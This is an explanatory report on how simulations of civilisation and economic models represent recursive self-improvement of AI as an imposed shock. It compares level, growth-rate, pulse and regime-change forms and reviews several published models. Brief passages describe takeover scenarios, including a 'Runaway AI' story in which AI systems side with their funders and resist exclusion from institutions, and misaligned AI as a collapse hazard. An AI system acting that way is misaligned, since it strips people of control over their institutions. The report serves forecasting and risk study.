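# Recursive self-improvement as a shock in simulations of society, and what fast-takeoff assumptions do to the results

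## What does it mean to model self-improving AI as a shock?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Some quantitative models of the future, from simulations of whole civilisations to the large economic models used in policy studies, represent this process as a single event. The model runs as usual until a chosen date, when technology jumps or starts to grow faster, or machines start taking over work at a higher rate. The modeller then looks at what happens to output, wages, population or whatever else the model covers. Economists call this kind of change a shock, meaning that the modeller imposes it from outside the model and chooses its date, size and duration. A shock need not be harmful, and a sudden gain is called a positive shock.

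### Good's argument and what became of it

The idea that self-improvement would come as an event, with a before and an after, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity, and he expected such machines to design all later machines. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

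Good's argument depends on the word "unquestionably", not on the date of his forecast, which failed. The premise that a machine can design a better one establishes only that a next step exists, not how large it is or how long it takes. If each generation of machines adds half the improvement that the previous one added, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the process. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky also starts from Good's paragraph, and turns it into a question about growth rates, namely what the return is on using intelligence to produce more intelligence.

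Yudkowsky also popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", which people have used inconsistently ever since, as Cunningham and colleagues complain. The loosest usage covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as nearly all do. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". The difference matters for policy. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, objects that the public argument conflates the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI with the surrender of human control over AI companies.

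For a modeller, four things need separating, because each would enter a model at a different place.

Automated AI research is AI doing the work of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI that can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, so a laboratory could meet their definition and still employ people. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one stated level of capability to a much higher one. A claim about its length means little unless the author specifies both levels. A fast takeoff is too short for institutions to adjust while it happens, which usually means days to about a year. Effects on society are changes in output, jobs, power and safety.

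None of these guarantees the next. Automation does not speed up progress if ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Progress can also speed up with people still in charge. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with human researchers in control and AI largely assisting them.

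AI capabilities can arrive long before their effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and revised by people, distinguishes between technical capability, deployment and societal transformation. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is much larger than the ten to fifteen years by which wording alone can move such answers.

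### The models, and where technology sits in them

Six kinds of model matter here. A system dynamics model tracks a handful of stocks, such as population, capital and resources, together with the flows that fill and drain them and the loops through which each stock affects the others. An agent-based model follows many separate people, firms or states that act on simple rules, and society's course is the sum of what they do. A scenario simulation with random draws, or Monte Carlo simulation, runs the same future thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. (Strictly, this is a way of running a model, and it works with any of the others.)

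The remaining kinds come from economics. A growth model describes a whole economy with a few equations in which capital, labour and technology produce output. A computable general equilibrium model splits the economy into industries, households and governments and solves for the prices at which supply meets demand in every market. The modeller changes one thing, such as the productivity of one industry, and compares the solutions before and after. An integrated assessment model joins an economic model to a model of another system, usually the climate.

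In all of them, the modeller has to decide where technology comes from. A growth model might define output as Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity, the output that a given combination of labour and capital yields. If technology is exogenous, the modeller specifies a path for A, such as growth of 1 per cent a year, and nothing in the model can alter it. If technology is endogenous, the model's own equations produce it. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard example by the economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = L^λ·A^(1−β), where L now counts only research labour and the exponent on A captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Once AI capability joins L as an input to research, the equations contain the loop that Good described.

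Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model built on this plan. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise the stock of effective computing power. That stock determines how many work tasks AI can perform. Automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested in AI. The user sets parameters, such as the returns to research and investment or the computing power that full automation requires, but doesn't set a date for a breakthrough, so any takeoff in growth comes from the equations.

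Whether an input is exogenous or endogenous depends on what the modeller includes in the model. Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute (the computing power used to build an AI model) as a fixed outside input in their baseline version, then make it part of the feedback in a later version by letting economic output pay for it.

### Four forms of positive shock

Let B(t) = A₀·e^(gt) be the path technology would follow without a breakthrough, growing at rate g from a starting level A₀, and let T be the date of the shock. Before T, technology follows this path in every case.

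| Form | Technology from T onwards |
|---|---|
| Level shock | A(t) = J·B(t), with J above 1 |
| Growth-rate shock | A(t) = B(t)·e^(Δ(t−T)) |
| Pulse of length D | A(t) = B(t)·e^(Δ(t−T)) until T + D, then A(t) = B(t)·e^(ΔD) |
| Change of regime | dA/dt = kA^p replaces dA/dt = gA |

A level shock of J = 1.5 permanently raises technology 50 per cent above its old path but leaves its growth rate unchanged. A growth-rate shock permanently adds Δ to the growth rate, so the gap from the old path compounds without limit. A pulse adds Δ for only D years and leaves a permanent level gain. For example, ten extra percentage points of growth for ten years multiply technology by about 2.7, the same gain a level shock of J = 2.7 produces immediately. The two paths differ only during those ten years, which matters if something can break in that time.

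There is a good technical case for the pulse. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model-building more than others, and some of those parts have limited room for improvement. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip achieves 50 per cent of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double it. Such a spurt ends when the easy part can't be improved any further and progress is limited by a part that AI cannot improve.

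A change of regime replaces the rule by which technology grows. If the growth rate does not jump at time T, when the rule changes, it is afterwards g·(A/A_T)^(p−1), where g is the growth rate before the change, A is the level of technology and A_T is its level at T. With p = 1.5, the growth rate is still g at T, but it is 41 per cent higher once technology has doubled, and it keeps rising as technology grows. For any constant p above 1, technology reaches infinity at a finite date under this equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) draws attention to a neglected class of growth paths that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date.

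Verbal scenarios are fairly easy to translate into these forms. In one future that Anthropic describes, AI progress stalls while today's systems spread through the economy. A modeller could represent this as a level shock phased in over the years of adoption. In another, AI laboratories keep making compounding efficiency gains while people set the direction, which resembles a growth-rate shock. An AI system that builds its own successor would need to be modelled as a change of regime.

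One year of data is too little to tell whether the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is a lasting growth-rate shock, the first year of a pulse or the early part of a new regime.

### A fixed date or a yearly probability

The modeller can set T to a fixed date, such as 2035, and repeat the run with other dates, or draw T at random using a yearly probability h, also called a hazard rate. If h is constant, the chance that the breakthrough comes in year n is h·(1−h)^(n−1), and the average wait is 1/h years. With h at 3 per cent, the average wait is 33 years, and the chance of a breakthrough within twenty years is 46 per cent. A constant h also makes the first year the most likely one for the breakthrough. A modeller who thinks that the breakthrough needs several more years of groundwork should let h rise over time.

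Published forecasts can be converted into yearly hazard rates by assuming that the rate is constant. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. That is about 29 per cent a year. Counted from 2023, the survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task gives just under 3 per cent a year, and the median of 2116 for full automation of labour gives about 0.7 per cent. Even within a single survey, the choice of event changes the hazard rate by a factor of about four.

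### Five choices

Whoever imposes a shock has to settle five things:

1. Which variable changes. Candidates include total factor productivity, the share of tasks that machines perform, and the efficiency of AI software. They are not interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues take the efficiency of AI algorithms to triple every year, and no economy's productivity does anything of the kind. Anyone who copies a speed-up in AI research straight into total factor productivity has assumed that all of it gets through.
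2. When it changes, by a fixed date or a random draw.
3. By how much. This is J for a level shock, Δ for a growth-rate shock or a pulse, and p and k for a new regime. "Twice as fast" is not yet a number: doubling a growth rate of 1 per cent adds one point, and doubling a rate of 30 per cent adds thirty.
4. For how long. Leaving out an end date amounts to choosing forever.
5. What else changes at the same time.

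The fifth is the easiest to overlook. Cunningham and colleagues list several things that plausibly change with the speed of AI progress: the cost of moving workers between jobs, how far institutions lag behind, power gaps between firms and between states, and the risk from misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend). If the modeller raises A and leaves the rest alone, the simulated society gets the gain without the problems that may come with it.

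A shock that everybody in the model anticipates is a different experiment from one that surprises them, even if A follows the same path in both. In GATE's baseline version, an idealised planner has perfect foresight and invests accordingly. An optional add-on replaces this foresight with uncertain beliefs that investors update as results come in.

### Why impose a shock at all?

Modelling self-improving AI as a shock is appealing partly because it is convenient. A modeller with a working simulation of, say, population and resources can add a shock in one line of code, whereas building an AI industry into the model might take years.

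A better reason to model self-improvement as a shock is that little is known about the strength of the feedback behind it. That strength depends on how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and Cunningham and colleagues have "almost no evidence" for that number. The companies that could supply the evidence have reasons not to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Given how little is known, imposing a shock is at least candid, because the modeller asks what would happen if self-improvement occurred without claiming to explain its cause. Sarma and colleagues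 recommend using AI forecasts in much this way, to structure scenarios for planning.

A model's time step can also force it to treat self-improvement as a shock. Many models advance a year or more at a time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. In an annual model, all of that progress would fall between two steps, so it could only appear as a jump. Writing the feedback loop into the equations would not solve this. Ord shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote requires the generation time, the time to go once round the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero, and a model that updates technology once a year holds it at one year.

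The drawback of imposing a shock is that the model leaves out the developments leading up to it. Sarma and colleagues want governments to tie their plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems that complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or AI taking over more than half of AI research. In a model with an imposed shock, these indicators have no values before T, so nobody can use the model to test whether acting on them would have helped.

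Modelling AI as an imposed shock also removes society's influence on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and they expect even minor obstacles to deployment to slow revenue and further investment if progress still depends on more computing power. A richer economy can also speed up progress by paying for more chips. An imposed shock leaves out both effects, so it arrives at the same time even if the simulated country has just banned data centres or can no longer afford them.

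## How do simulations of civilisation represent an AI breakthrough?

A simulation of civilisation follows the world's technology, economy, resources or population over decades or centuries. In three recent simulations and one long-run energy model, AI affects a different variable in each: the growth rate of the economy, the yearly risk of collapse, pollution, or the demand for electricity. Only one of the four includes a breakthrough with a date, and it turns a dramatic story into a much more modest number.

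### Runaway AI as a faster growth rate

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, projected 19 indicators of the state of the world to 2075, including transistors per chip, patents, world GDP, armed conflicts, migration, biodiversity and obesity. For most indicators they had ten to fifty or more years of data, which they summarised as a compound annual growth rate (the constant yearly rate that would produce the same overall change). They extended those rates to 2075 to get a baseline.

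They then wrote five stories about the year 2075, picked one or two key events in each, and converted the events into changes in the growth rates. "High" means a 50 per cent change in the growth rate, "medium" 30 per cent and "low" 0 to 10 per cent, with a plus or minus sign for the direction.

In the Runaway AI story, nothing resembling general intelligence exists for the first few decades after 2025. This changes abruptly around 2050, when AI systems side with the social groups that paid for them. Attempts to keep them out of key institutions fail, and by 2070 the governing class consists of human-machine hybrids with IQs above 250. The model represents this as High+ growth from 2050 to 2075 for most indicators and High− growth for the social ones. The breakthrough is thus a growth-rate shock at a fixed date, equal in size to half the previous growth rate. Because the projection stops in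 2075, a lasting shock would look identical to a 25-year pulse.

World GDP grows at 3.5 per cent a year in the baseline, and High+ raises this to 5.25 per cent. After 25 years, output is about 52 per cent above the baseline. (Starting from 3 per cent, which becomes 4.5, the gain is 44 per cent.) The baseline economy would reach the same output twelve years later, so the hybrids with IQs above 250 bring the economy of 2087 forward to 2075, which is far short of an intelligence explosion. For output to end up ten times above the baseline, GDP would have to grow by about 13.5 per cent a year, nearly four times the baseline rate, and the scale has no step that high.

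The rule also produces very different shocks for different indicators:

| Indicator | Baseline growth per year | High+ growth per year | Level after 25 years, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | 41% | 61.5% | 30 times |
| Connected devices | 11% | 16.5% | 3.4 times |
| Patent applications | 4% | 6% | 1.6 times |
| World GDP | 3.5% | 5.25% | 1.5 times |
| Primary energy use | 2% | 3% | 1.3 times |
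| Trade as a share of GDP | 1% | 1.5% | 1.1 times |

The last two columns show the 50 per cent rule applied without adjustment. Undheim and Ahmad adjusted some projections slightly because they found the fastest growth rates unrealistic over such a long period. But the pattern comes from the rule, which bases the size of the shock on how fast the indicator was already growing. An indicator that isn't growing therefore gets no shock, whatever AI might do for it.

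Another of their stories, Growth and Collapse, shows more clearly how much is lost when a story is converted into model inputs. In it, fusion power raises energy output a thousandfold by 2050, and they put all 19 indicators on a High+ path from 2030 to 2050. Primary energy use then grows by 3 per cent a year instead of 2, so after twenty years the world uses about 1.8 times as much energy as at the start, compared with 1.5 times in the baseline.

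The model's disaster shocks use the Great Depression as a guide to how long the damage lasts and when it is worst. Runaway AI has no such precedent, and its negative shock of 50 per cent is the largest the scale allows. Even then, a negative shock in this model usually means slower growth, not decline. The human development index, which rises 1 per cent a year in the baseline, would still rise by half a per cent a year in a world where people have lost control of their institutions.

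The model also applies high growth to most indicators, although in the story only certain elites benefit from it. If a group with a fifth of world output grew at the High+ rate while everybody else stayed on the baseline, world output in 2075 would be only 10 per cent above baseline, rather than 52. An agent-based model could represent this uneven growth, which a single curve for world GDP can't show.

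The curves also don't respond to each other much. Runaway AI brings a dramatic increase in conflicts between states, but GDP still rises on its high path. When the authors combine their scenarios, they impose negative growth. They acknowledge that they couldn't model all the relevant interactions, and they describe the exercise as a set of if-then conditions, not a prediction. They also point out that research on existential risk makes limited use of quantitative scenarios. One merit of their method is that anybody can redo it with a larger number. Their table of growth changes is a better starting point than the text, which uses "High −" for a slowdown in some places and for fairly strong growth in others.

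### A thousand years of collapse and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) follows ten imagined futures of Earth's civilisation for 1,000 years each. Its main measure is the duty cycle, the share of those years in which a civilisation is active, partly because a civilisation that keeps collapsing is hard to detect from another star.

The model has two quantities, technological capacity T and a stock of resources R. (T is technology here, no longer the date of a shock.) T starts at 1 and R at R₀. In every active year,

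T(t+1) = T(t) + r

R(t+1) = R(t) − δ

where r is the yearly gain in technology and δ the yearly use of resources. A civilisation collapses if R reaches zero. It also collapses if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each year, falls below the hazard rate h. On collapse, technology drops to c_f·T and resources to zero. Nothing changes for the next r_d years. After that, resources return to r_f·R₀, a fraction of the original stock, and growth resumes.

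These are the values for the ten futures:

| Future | r | R₀ | δ | c_f | r_d (years) | r_f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother Is Watching | 0.0020 | 400 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Wild West | 0.0026 | 700 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Golden Age | 0.0001 | 2400 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Living with the Land | 0.0060 | 600 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Transhumanism | 0.0003 | 2500 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.0005 |
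| Sword of Damocles | 0.0018 | 1600 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Restoration | 0.0060 | 400 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Ouroboros | 0.0015 | 800 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0.0011 | 900 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Out of Eden | 0.0002 | 2700 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The growth rates r come from an earlier study that developed the ten scenarios. Blanco and colleagues chose the other values to fit the stories, and they acknowledge that the numbers for collapse and recovery are not based on observation. They ran each future 200 times with small random variations in every parameter except r and h.

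Golden Age and Out of Eden cannot collapse, because their resource use and hazard rate are both zero. Transhumanism gets through the millennium without a collapse in about two-thirds of the runs. The other seven futures collapse in every run, but their duty cycles range from 0.38 for Living with the Land to 0.91 for Deus Ex Machina.

In this model, misaligned AI is one of several examples of what the hazard rate h might represent. Others include interstellar conflict and catastrophic environmental feedbacks. The probability of such an event is the same every year, however advanced a civilisation's technology. Deus Ex Machina is described as aggressive technological expansion with a risk of instability, but its hazard rate is zero, so AI can't go wrong in that future.

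Technological growth in the model does not resemble an AI takeoff either. Technology grows fastest in Restoration and in Living with the Land, a low-impact society that lives within ecological limits. In Transhumanism, the future with a "post-biological" civilisation, it grows by 0.0003 a year, or 30 per cent over an uninterrupted millennium. Blanco and colleagues call linear growth a significant simplification and say that a linear model may not capture radical transformations such as the emergence of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can).

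### A jump in technology that changes nothing

One possible fix for this is to add a level shock, so that T doubles in the year of the breakthrough. The effect can be worked out from the equations.

Leave the random hazard aside for a moment. The first active period then lasts R₀/δ years. Every later one lasts r_f·R₀/δ years, and gaps of r_d years separate them. In Deus Ex Machina, resources last for 900/1.3, or about 692 years. The civilisation lies dormant until about year 762 and restarts with 315 units, which would last until just after year 1,000. It is active for about 930 of the 1,000 years. The simulated averages are close to this, with a first collapse around year 689 and a duty cycle of about 0.91. (The duty cycle comes out a little lower because, with random variation, some runs collapse a second time before the end.)

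Neither T nor r appears in that calculation, and technology doesn't affect the random hazard either. Multiplying T by a million would therefore leave the duty cycle unchanged. Even if technology followed dT/dt = kT^p with p above 1 and reached infinity in year 50, the civilisation would still run out of resources in year 692. The study's other three measures are the time to the first collapse, the number of collapses and the share of runs without any. A jump in technology doesn't change these either, because they depend only on when collapses happen.

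The paper's sensitivity analysis supports this. It leaves out c_f, the fraction of technology that survives a collapse, because c_f had a negligible effect on all four measures. According to the equations, the effect should be exactly zero, since c_f acts only on T. It is therefore a little odd that the paper also recommends raising c_f to make civilisation more resilient, because this would preserve technology, which has no benefit in the model.

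The jump does greatly change T itself. In Deus Ex Machina, doubling technology at the start adds 1 to T, which grows by 0.0011 a year, so the jump equals about 909 years of progress. That is nearly as much as the civilisation would achieve in all its active years. If the doubling comes in year 300, when T has reached 1.33, it equals about 1,200 years of progress.

But because growth is linear, the gain doesn't speed up later progress the way it would if technology contributed to research, and it affects nothing else in the model. Every collapse also multiplies what is left of the gain by c_f, so even a gain equal to a millennium's progress can almost vanish. In Deus Ex Machina, half of it disappears around year 692. In Living with the Land, which collapses in about years 240 and 364, a gain made at the start is down to 4 per cent after the second collapse.

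### What else the modeller would have to change

The breakthrough matters here only if the modeller connects T to resources, recovery or the hazard. Blanco and colleagues suggest linking T to resources as future work, since asteroid mining or nuclear fusion would give a civilisation access to more of them. Their model doesn't contain this link, but its effect is easy to work out.

Doubling T at the start of Deus Ex Machina can save or wreck the civilisation, depending on a link between technology and resource use that the modeller had to invent. If the new technology halves resource use, δ falls from 1.3 to 0.65, the stock lasts 1,385 years, and the civilisation gets through the millennium without a collapse. If people instead use the technology to extract resources twice as fast, δ rises to 2.6, the first collapse comes in year 346, three more follow, and the duty cycle falls to about 0.72.

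Once the link exists, the date of the breakthrough also matters, because a later breakthrough has to be larger to have the same effect. To avoid running out before year 1,000, Deus Ex Machina needs to cut its resource use by 31 per cent if it starts at once, 34 per cent if it starts in year 100, 62 per cent in year 500 and 88 per cent in year 650.

The hazard rate, h, should also be varied. If the breakthrough added a danger of 0.1 per cent a year to Deus Ex Machina from the start, there would be an even chance that a random disaster ended the first active period before resource depletion did. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance would be 97 per cent. In Sword of Damocles, h is already 0.5 per cent and the initial resources would last 1,600 years. An AI that eliminated the hazard would therefore prevent every collapse in the millennium, but saving resources alone would not delay a typical first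 collapse, which comes within about 200 years.

To test sensitivity, Blanco and colleagues varied one parameter at a time in each of the seven collapse-prone futures. They varied resource use (δ) from 0.1 to 2.5, the recovery fraction (r_f) from 0.10 to 0.80, r_d from 5 to 100 years and the hazard rate (h) from 0 to 0.005. Resource use and the recovery fraction had the largest effects everywhere except in Sword of Damocles, where the hazard rate dominated. The effects of resource use and the recovery fraction also had sharp thresholds. A small change near a threshold altered the duty cycle a lot, while the same change elsewhere hardly altered it. The equations put one threshold for δ at R₀/1000, which is 0.9 for Deus Ex Machina. Below it, a civilisation without random hazards avoids collapse altogether.

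The recovery fraction, r_f, works differently. In Ouroboros, the future built around repeated collapse, values of r_f up to 0.15 gave three collapses, values from 0.20 to 0.50 gave two, and 0.60 gave one. The paper attributes the last result to a later first collapse, but in its equations r_f has no effect until the first collapse has happened. A high r_f instead postpones the second collapse until after year 1,000. An AI breakthrough that helped people rebuild would therefore have a large effect in this model, but only if civilisation had already collapsed once.

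The authors conclude that reducing resource consumption may be at least as important as reducing existential hazards. That ranking depends on the range they allowed for h. Its ceiling is 0.5 per cent a year, or one disaster every 200 active years on average, and half of the ten futures start with no hazard at all. Someone who put the risk from advanced AI at 2 per cent a year would get active periods of about 50 years in Deus Ex Machina, separated by 70-year gaps, and would rank reducing the hazard first.

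### AI as a source of pollution

World3 is a system dynamics model of population, industry, resources, agriculture and pollution from 1900 to 2100. It became famous through *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report which argued that growth would run into the limits of a finite planet. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) added AI to the 2004 version. They represented AI as a set of data centres, without modelling intelligence or a breakthrough.

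The model converts the share of industrial output that the world spends on AI into long-lived pollution through two coefficients, one for carbon and one for electronic waste. Both coefficients decline as computing becomes more efficient and recycling improves, but neither can fall below a minimum value. The model adds this pollution to that from industry and farming, and the total affects the rest of the model.

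Pollution peaks later in the AI version than in the standard scenario, and 4 per cent higher. The percentage gap then widens, from about 22 per cent in 2060 to 45 per cent in 2100, because pollution declines more slowly after its peak in the AI version. Humanity's ecological footprint (roughly, the land needed to support it and absorb its pollution) is 11 per cent larger in 2100 than in the standard scenario. The authors offer these figures as a proof of concept. Estimates of AI's footprint can differ by a factor of ten depending on the source, and some of the parameter values are approximated from published totals.

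Guliyeva and colleagues' extended model does not directly connect AI to labour productivity, industrial output, land use or resource depletion. For studying a breakthrough, these omissions matter more than the changes they made. Part of the simulated world's output goes to AI each year, and the only return is pollution. Guliyeva and colleagues admit that the missing connections might matter as much as pollution does, or more, but they defend starting with the well-documented harms and adding benefits once those are proved. That is reasonable for measuring AI's environmental footprint, but it would fix the result of an experiment on self-improving AI in advance, because more AI could only make the world worse, just as more AI could only raise GDP in the Runaway AI scenario.

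World3 could accommodate a positive shock. One of its standard scenarios, Comprehensive Technology, combines doubled natural resources with exceptionally fast development and adoption of technology. Technology postpones the limits to growth considerably in this scenario, though its rising cost eventually reduces industrial output without causing a collapse. Guliyeva and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Gaya Herrington in which this scenario was one of the two closest to observed data. A modeller could start from it and have the faster technological development begin at the date of an AI breakthrough. Pollution from data centres would then counteract any gains AI brought in resources and efficiency, and it would no longer be obvious whether the overall effect was positive or negative.

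Guliyeva and colleagues propose something similar for later work. Their suggestions include both a rapid-growth scenario with soaring productivity, heavy resource use and high pollution, and a separate AI sector with its own stocks of capital, computing capacity and critical materials. They had tried to build such a sector but scaled the project back because it needed more data.

### AI as demand for electricity

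The Global Change Analysis Model, or GCAM, links energy, land use and greenhouse gas emissions to the economy. It is a partial equilibrium model, which means that it solves for prices in some markets and takes the rest of the economy as given. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, observe that long-term models of this kind rarely represent AI computing explicitly, and they added an AI sector for the United States. Its electricity use in year t is

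E(t) = S(t)·γ(t)

where S is the number of computing operations that the economy demands and γ is the electricity each operation needs, including cooling and other overheads.

In the paper's baseline, γ stays constant and AI data centres use about 830 terawatt-hours in 2050, roughly 10 per cent of all American electricity. Changing the price elasticity (the percentage change in demand when the price rises by 1 per cent) from −0.2 to −1.2 keeps electricity use within 5 per cent of the baseline. Income has a much larger effect. If demand for AI grows by 3.5 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income, instead of 2.5 per cent, electricity use around mid-century is about 150 per cent higher. Assumptions about efficiency matter just as much. In a variant where computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, electricity use falls so low that the paper calls the result implausible and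 treats the variant as a stress test.

The paper discusses a "post-AGI" era, but its scenarios contain no year in which general AI arrives. They also run in the opposite direction from Good's argument, because higher income leads to more AI but more AI doesn't lead to higher income. A modeller can still estimate a breakthrough's effect on the power system by imposing the extra income from outside. Even the mild version of runaway AI would seriously affect the grid. If American income rose 52 per cent above its baseline, as world output does under High+ growth, demand for AI computing at unchanged prices would be about 2.9 times as large with an income elasticity of 2.5, and 4.3 times as large with an elasticity of 3.5.

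The AI sector can't directly represent the progress that self-improving AI would probably make first, which is algorithms that achieve more with the same computation. In GCAM, S counts operations regardless of what they achieve, and γ is the electricity used per operation. If AI systems found a way to do today's work with a thousandth of the computation, neither number would change automatically. The modeller would have to decide whether S should fall a thousandfold, because the old work needed fewer operations, or rise, because people had found so much new work for AI.

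## How do large economic models represent an AI breakthrough?

Economic models include prices, so the effect of a breakthrough depends on where in the economy it arrives. A firm that could replace its staff with machines still has to compare their costs, and someone has to save the money to buy the machines. These models can also show who gains and who loses.

### Automation ten times as fast

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses a computable general equilibrium model with 17 regions, which cover more than 150 countries. Its overlapping generations include people of every age from 0 to 100, and adults plan their work and saving over the rest of their lives. Everyone belongs to one of three skill groups: the top 4 per cent of earners, the next 20 per cent and the remaining 76 per cent. Capital goes wherever in the world it earns most.

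Leaving aside income from fossil fuels, a region's output is

Q = φ·K^α·L₁^β₁·L₂^β₂·L₃^β₃

where K is capital, the three Ls are the labour of the three skill groups, and φ is total factor productivity. The exponents add up to 1. In an equation of this type, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, each exponent is also the share of income that goes to that input.

The model represents the AI breakthrough as a faster rise in α. Over time, firms gain access to a "frontier" technology with a higher α, and they choose between it and their old one. In the main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times as fast over thirty years as it would under business as usual, and capital's share rises from about 34 per cent to 60 per cent by 2060. "Ten times" refers to how quickly income shifts from workers to owners of capital, not to the speed of AI research.

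A higher α raises output only where capital is plentiful. The Cobb-Douglas equation makes output per worker proportional to (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)), where K/Y is the ratio of capital to output. Doubling that ratio raises output per worker by 43 per cent when α is 0.34 and nearly triples it when α is 0.60. But a technology that relies heavily on capital is unprofitable where capital is expensive and labour is cheap, so firms there keep the old one. In the model, China can't profitably adopt the frontier technology until 2046.

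The breakthrough raises GDP much more in the United States than in the world as a whole. Benzell and Ye put American GDP in 2050 at 71 per cent above the baseline in their summary and 75 per cent in their main text. Either figure means roughly two extra percentage points of growth a year. World GDP in 2050 hardly changes, because investors move their money to the adopting countries and growth elsewhere slows.

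Faster automation raises interest rates a lot because it increases the demand for investment and reduces the supply of savings, since people who expect to be much richer later spend more now. Under business as usual, by contrast, saving by the growing middle classes of Asia and the Middle East pushes the return on capital below 3 per cent within three decades. Global capital formation is slower until mid-century than it would be without AI, which Benzell and Ye attribute to the announcement of the technology. An unexpected breakthrough would not cause this early slowdown.

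Welfare rises by 49 per cent over the baseline for a low-skilled American born in 2020, and by 70 per cent for a high-skilled one. The dollar gains in labour income are less even, with the annual average rising by $10,000 for the low-skilled and $350,000 for the high-skilled between 2022 and 2060.

Two variants change other assumptions along with α, with large effects on the results. In "Skill Bias", the new technology also favours the top 4 per cent, and the low-skilled group's share of GDP drops from 22 per cent to 4 per cent by 2060. This halves the gain in American GDP, because a shortage of experts limits growth, and leaves every low-skilled person born before 2060 worse off than without AI. In "Better AI", adopting the frontier technology adds 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which roughly doubles American GDP by 2100 compared with the main scenario. The extra productivity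 alone would compound to only about 1.7 times over 76 years, so additional capital presumably accounts for the rest.

Mobile capital also limits what a government can do about inequality. Paying every American $5,000 a year would lower GDP in 2050 by 2 to 3 per cent if the money came from a progressive income tax or a consumption tax. If it came from a corporate tax, businesses would leave the country, and all three skill groups would be worse off.

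### What the 2026 version changes

*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) returns to the model with newer population forecasts and defines the speeds of automation more clearly. The American capital share reaches 37 per cent by 2050 under business as usual, 44 per cent in an "accelerated" scenario (four times the recent pace) and 60 per cent in a "transformative" one (ten times). The fastest scenario reaches that level a decade earlier than in the 2024 paper.

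These are the results for 2100 with the United Nations' 2024 population forecast:

| | Business as usual | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| American share of world GDP | 14.4% | 25.3% |
| Chinese share of world GDP | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Real return on capital | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| GDP per head in sub-Saharan Africa, relative to the US | 4.6% | 1.6% |

The return on capital was 5.9 per cent in 2017. An ageing world has many retirees with savings and few workers, so returns would normally collapse, but in this model fast automation prevents that. Sub-Saharan Africa, which starts at 5.9 per cent of the American level, falls further behind in both columns.

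The American lead depends partly on an assumed productivity path. By 2100, underlying American productivity is about 32 per cent above China's in every scenario. Faster automation magnifies any assumed lead because output per worker depends on productivity raised to the power 1/(1−α). If both countries use the same technology and pay the same for capital, American output per worker is 53 per cent higher than China's when α is 0.34 and about twice China's when α is 0.60.

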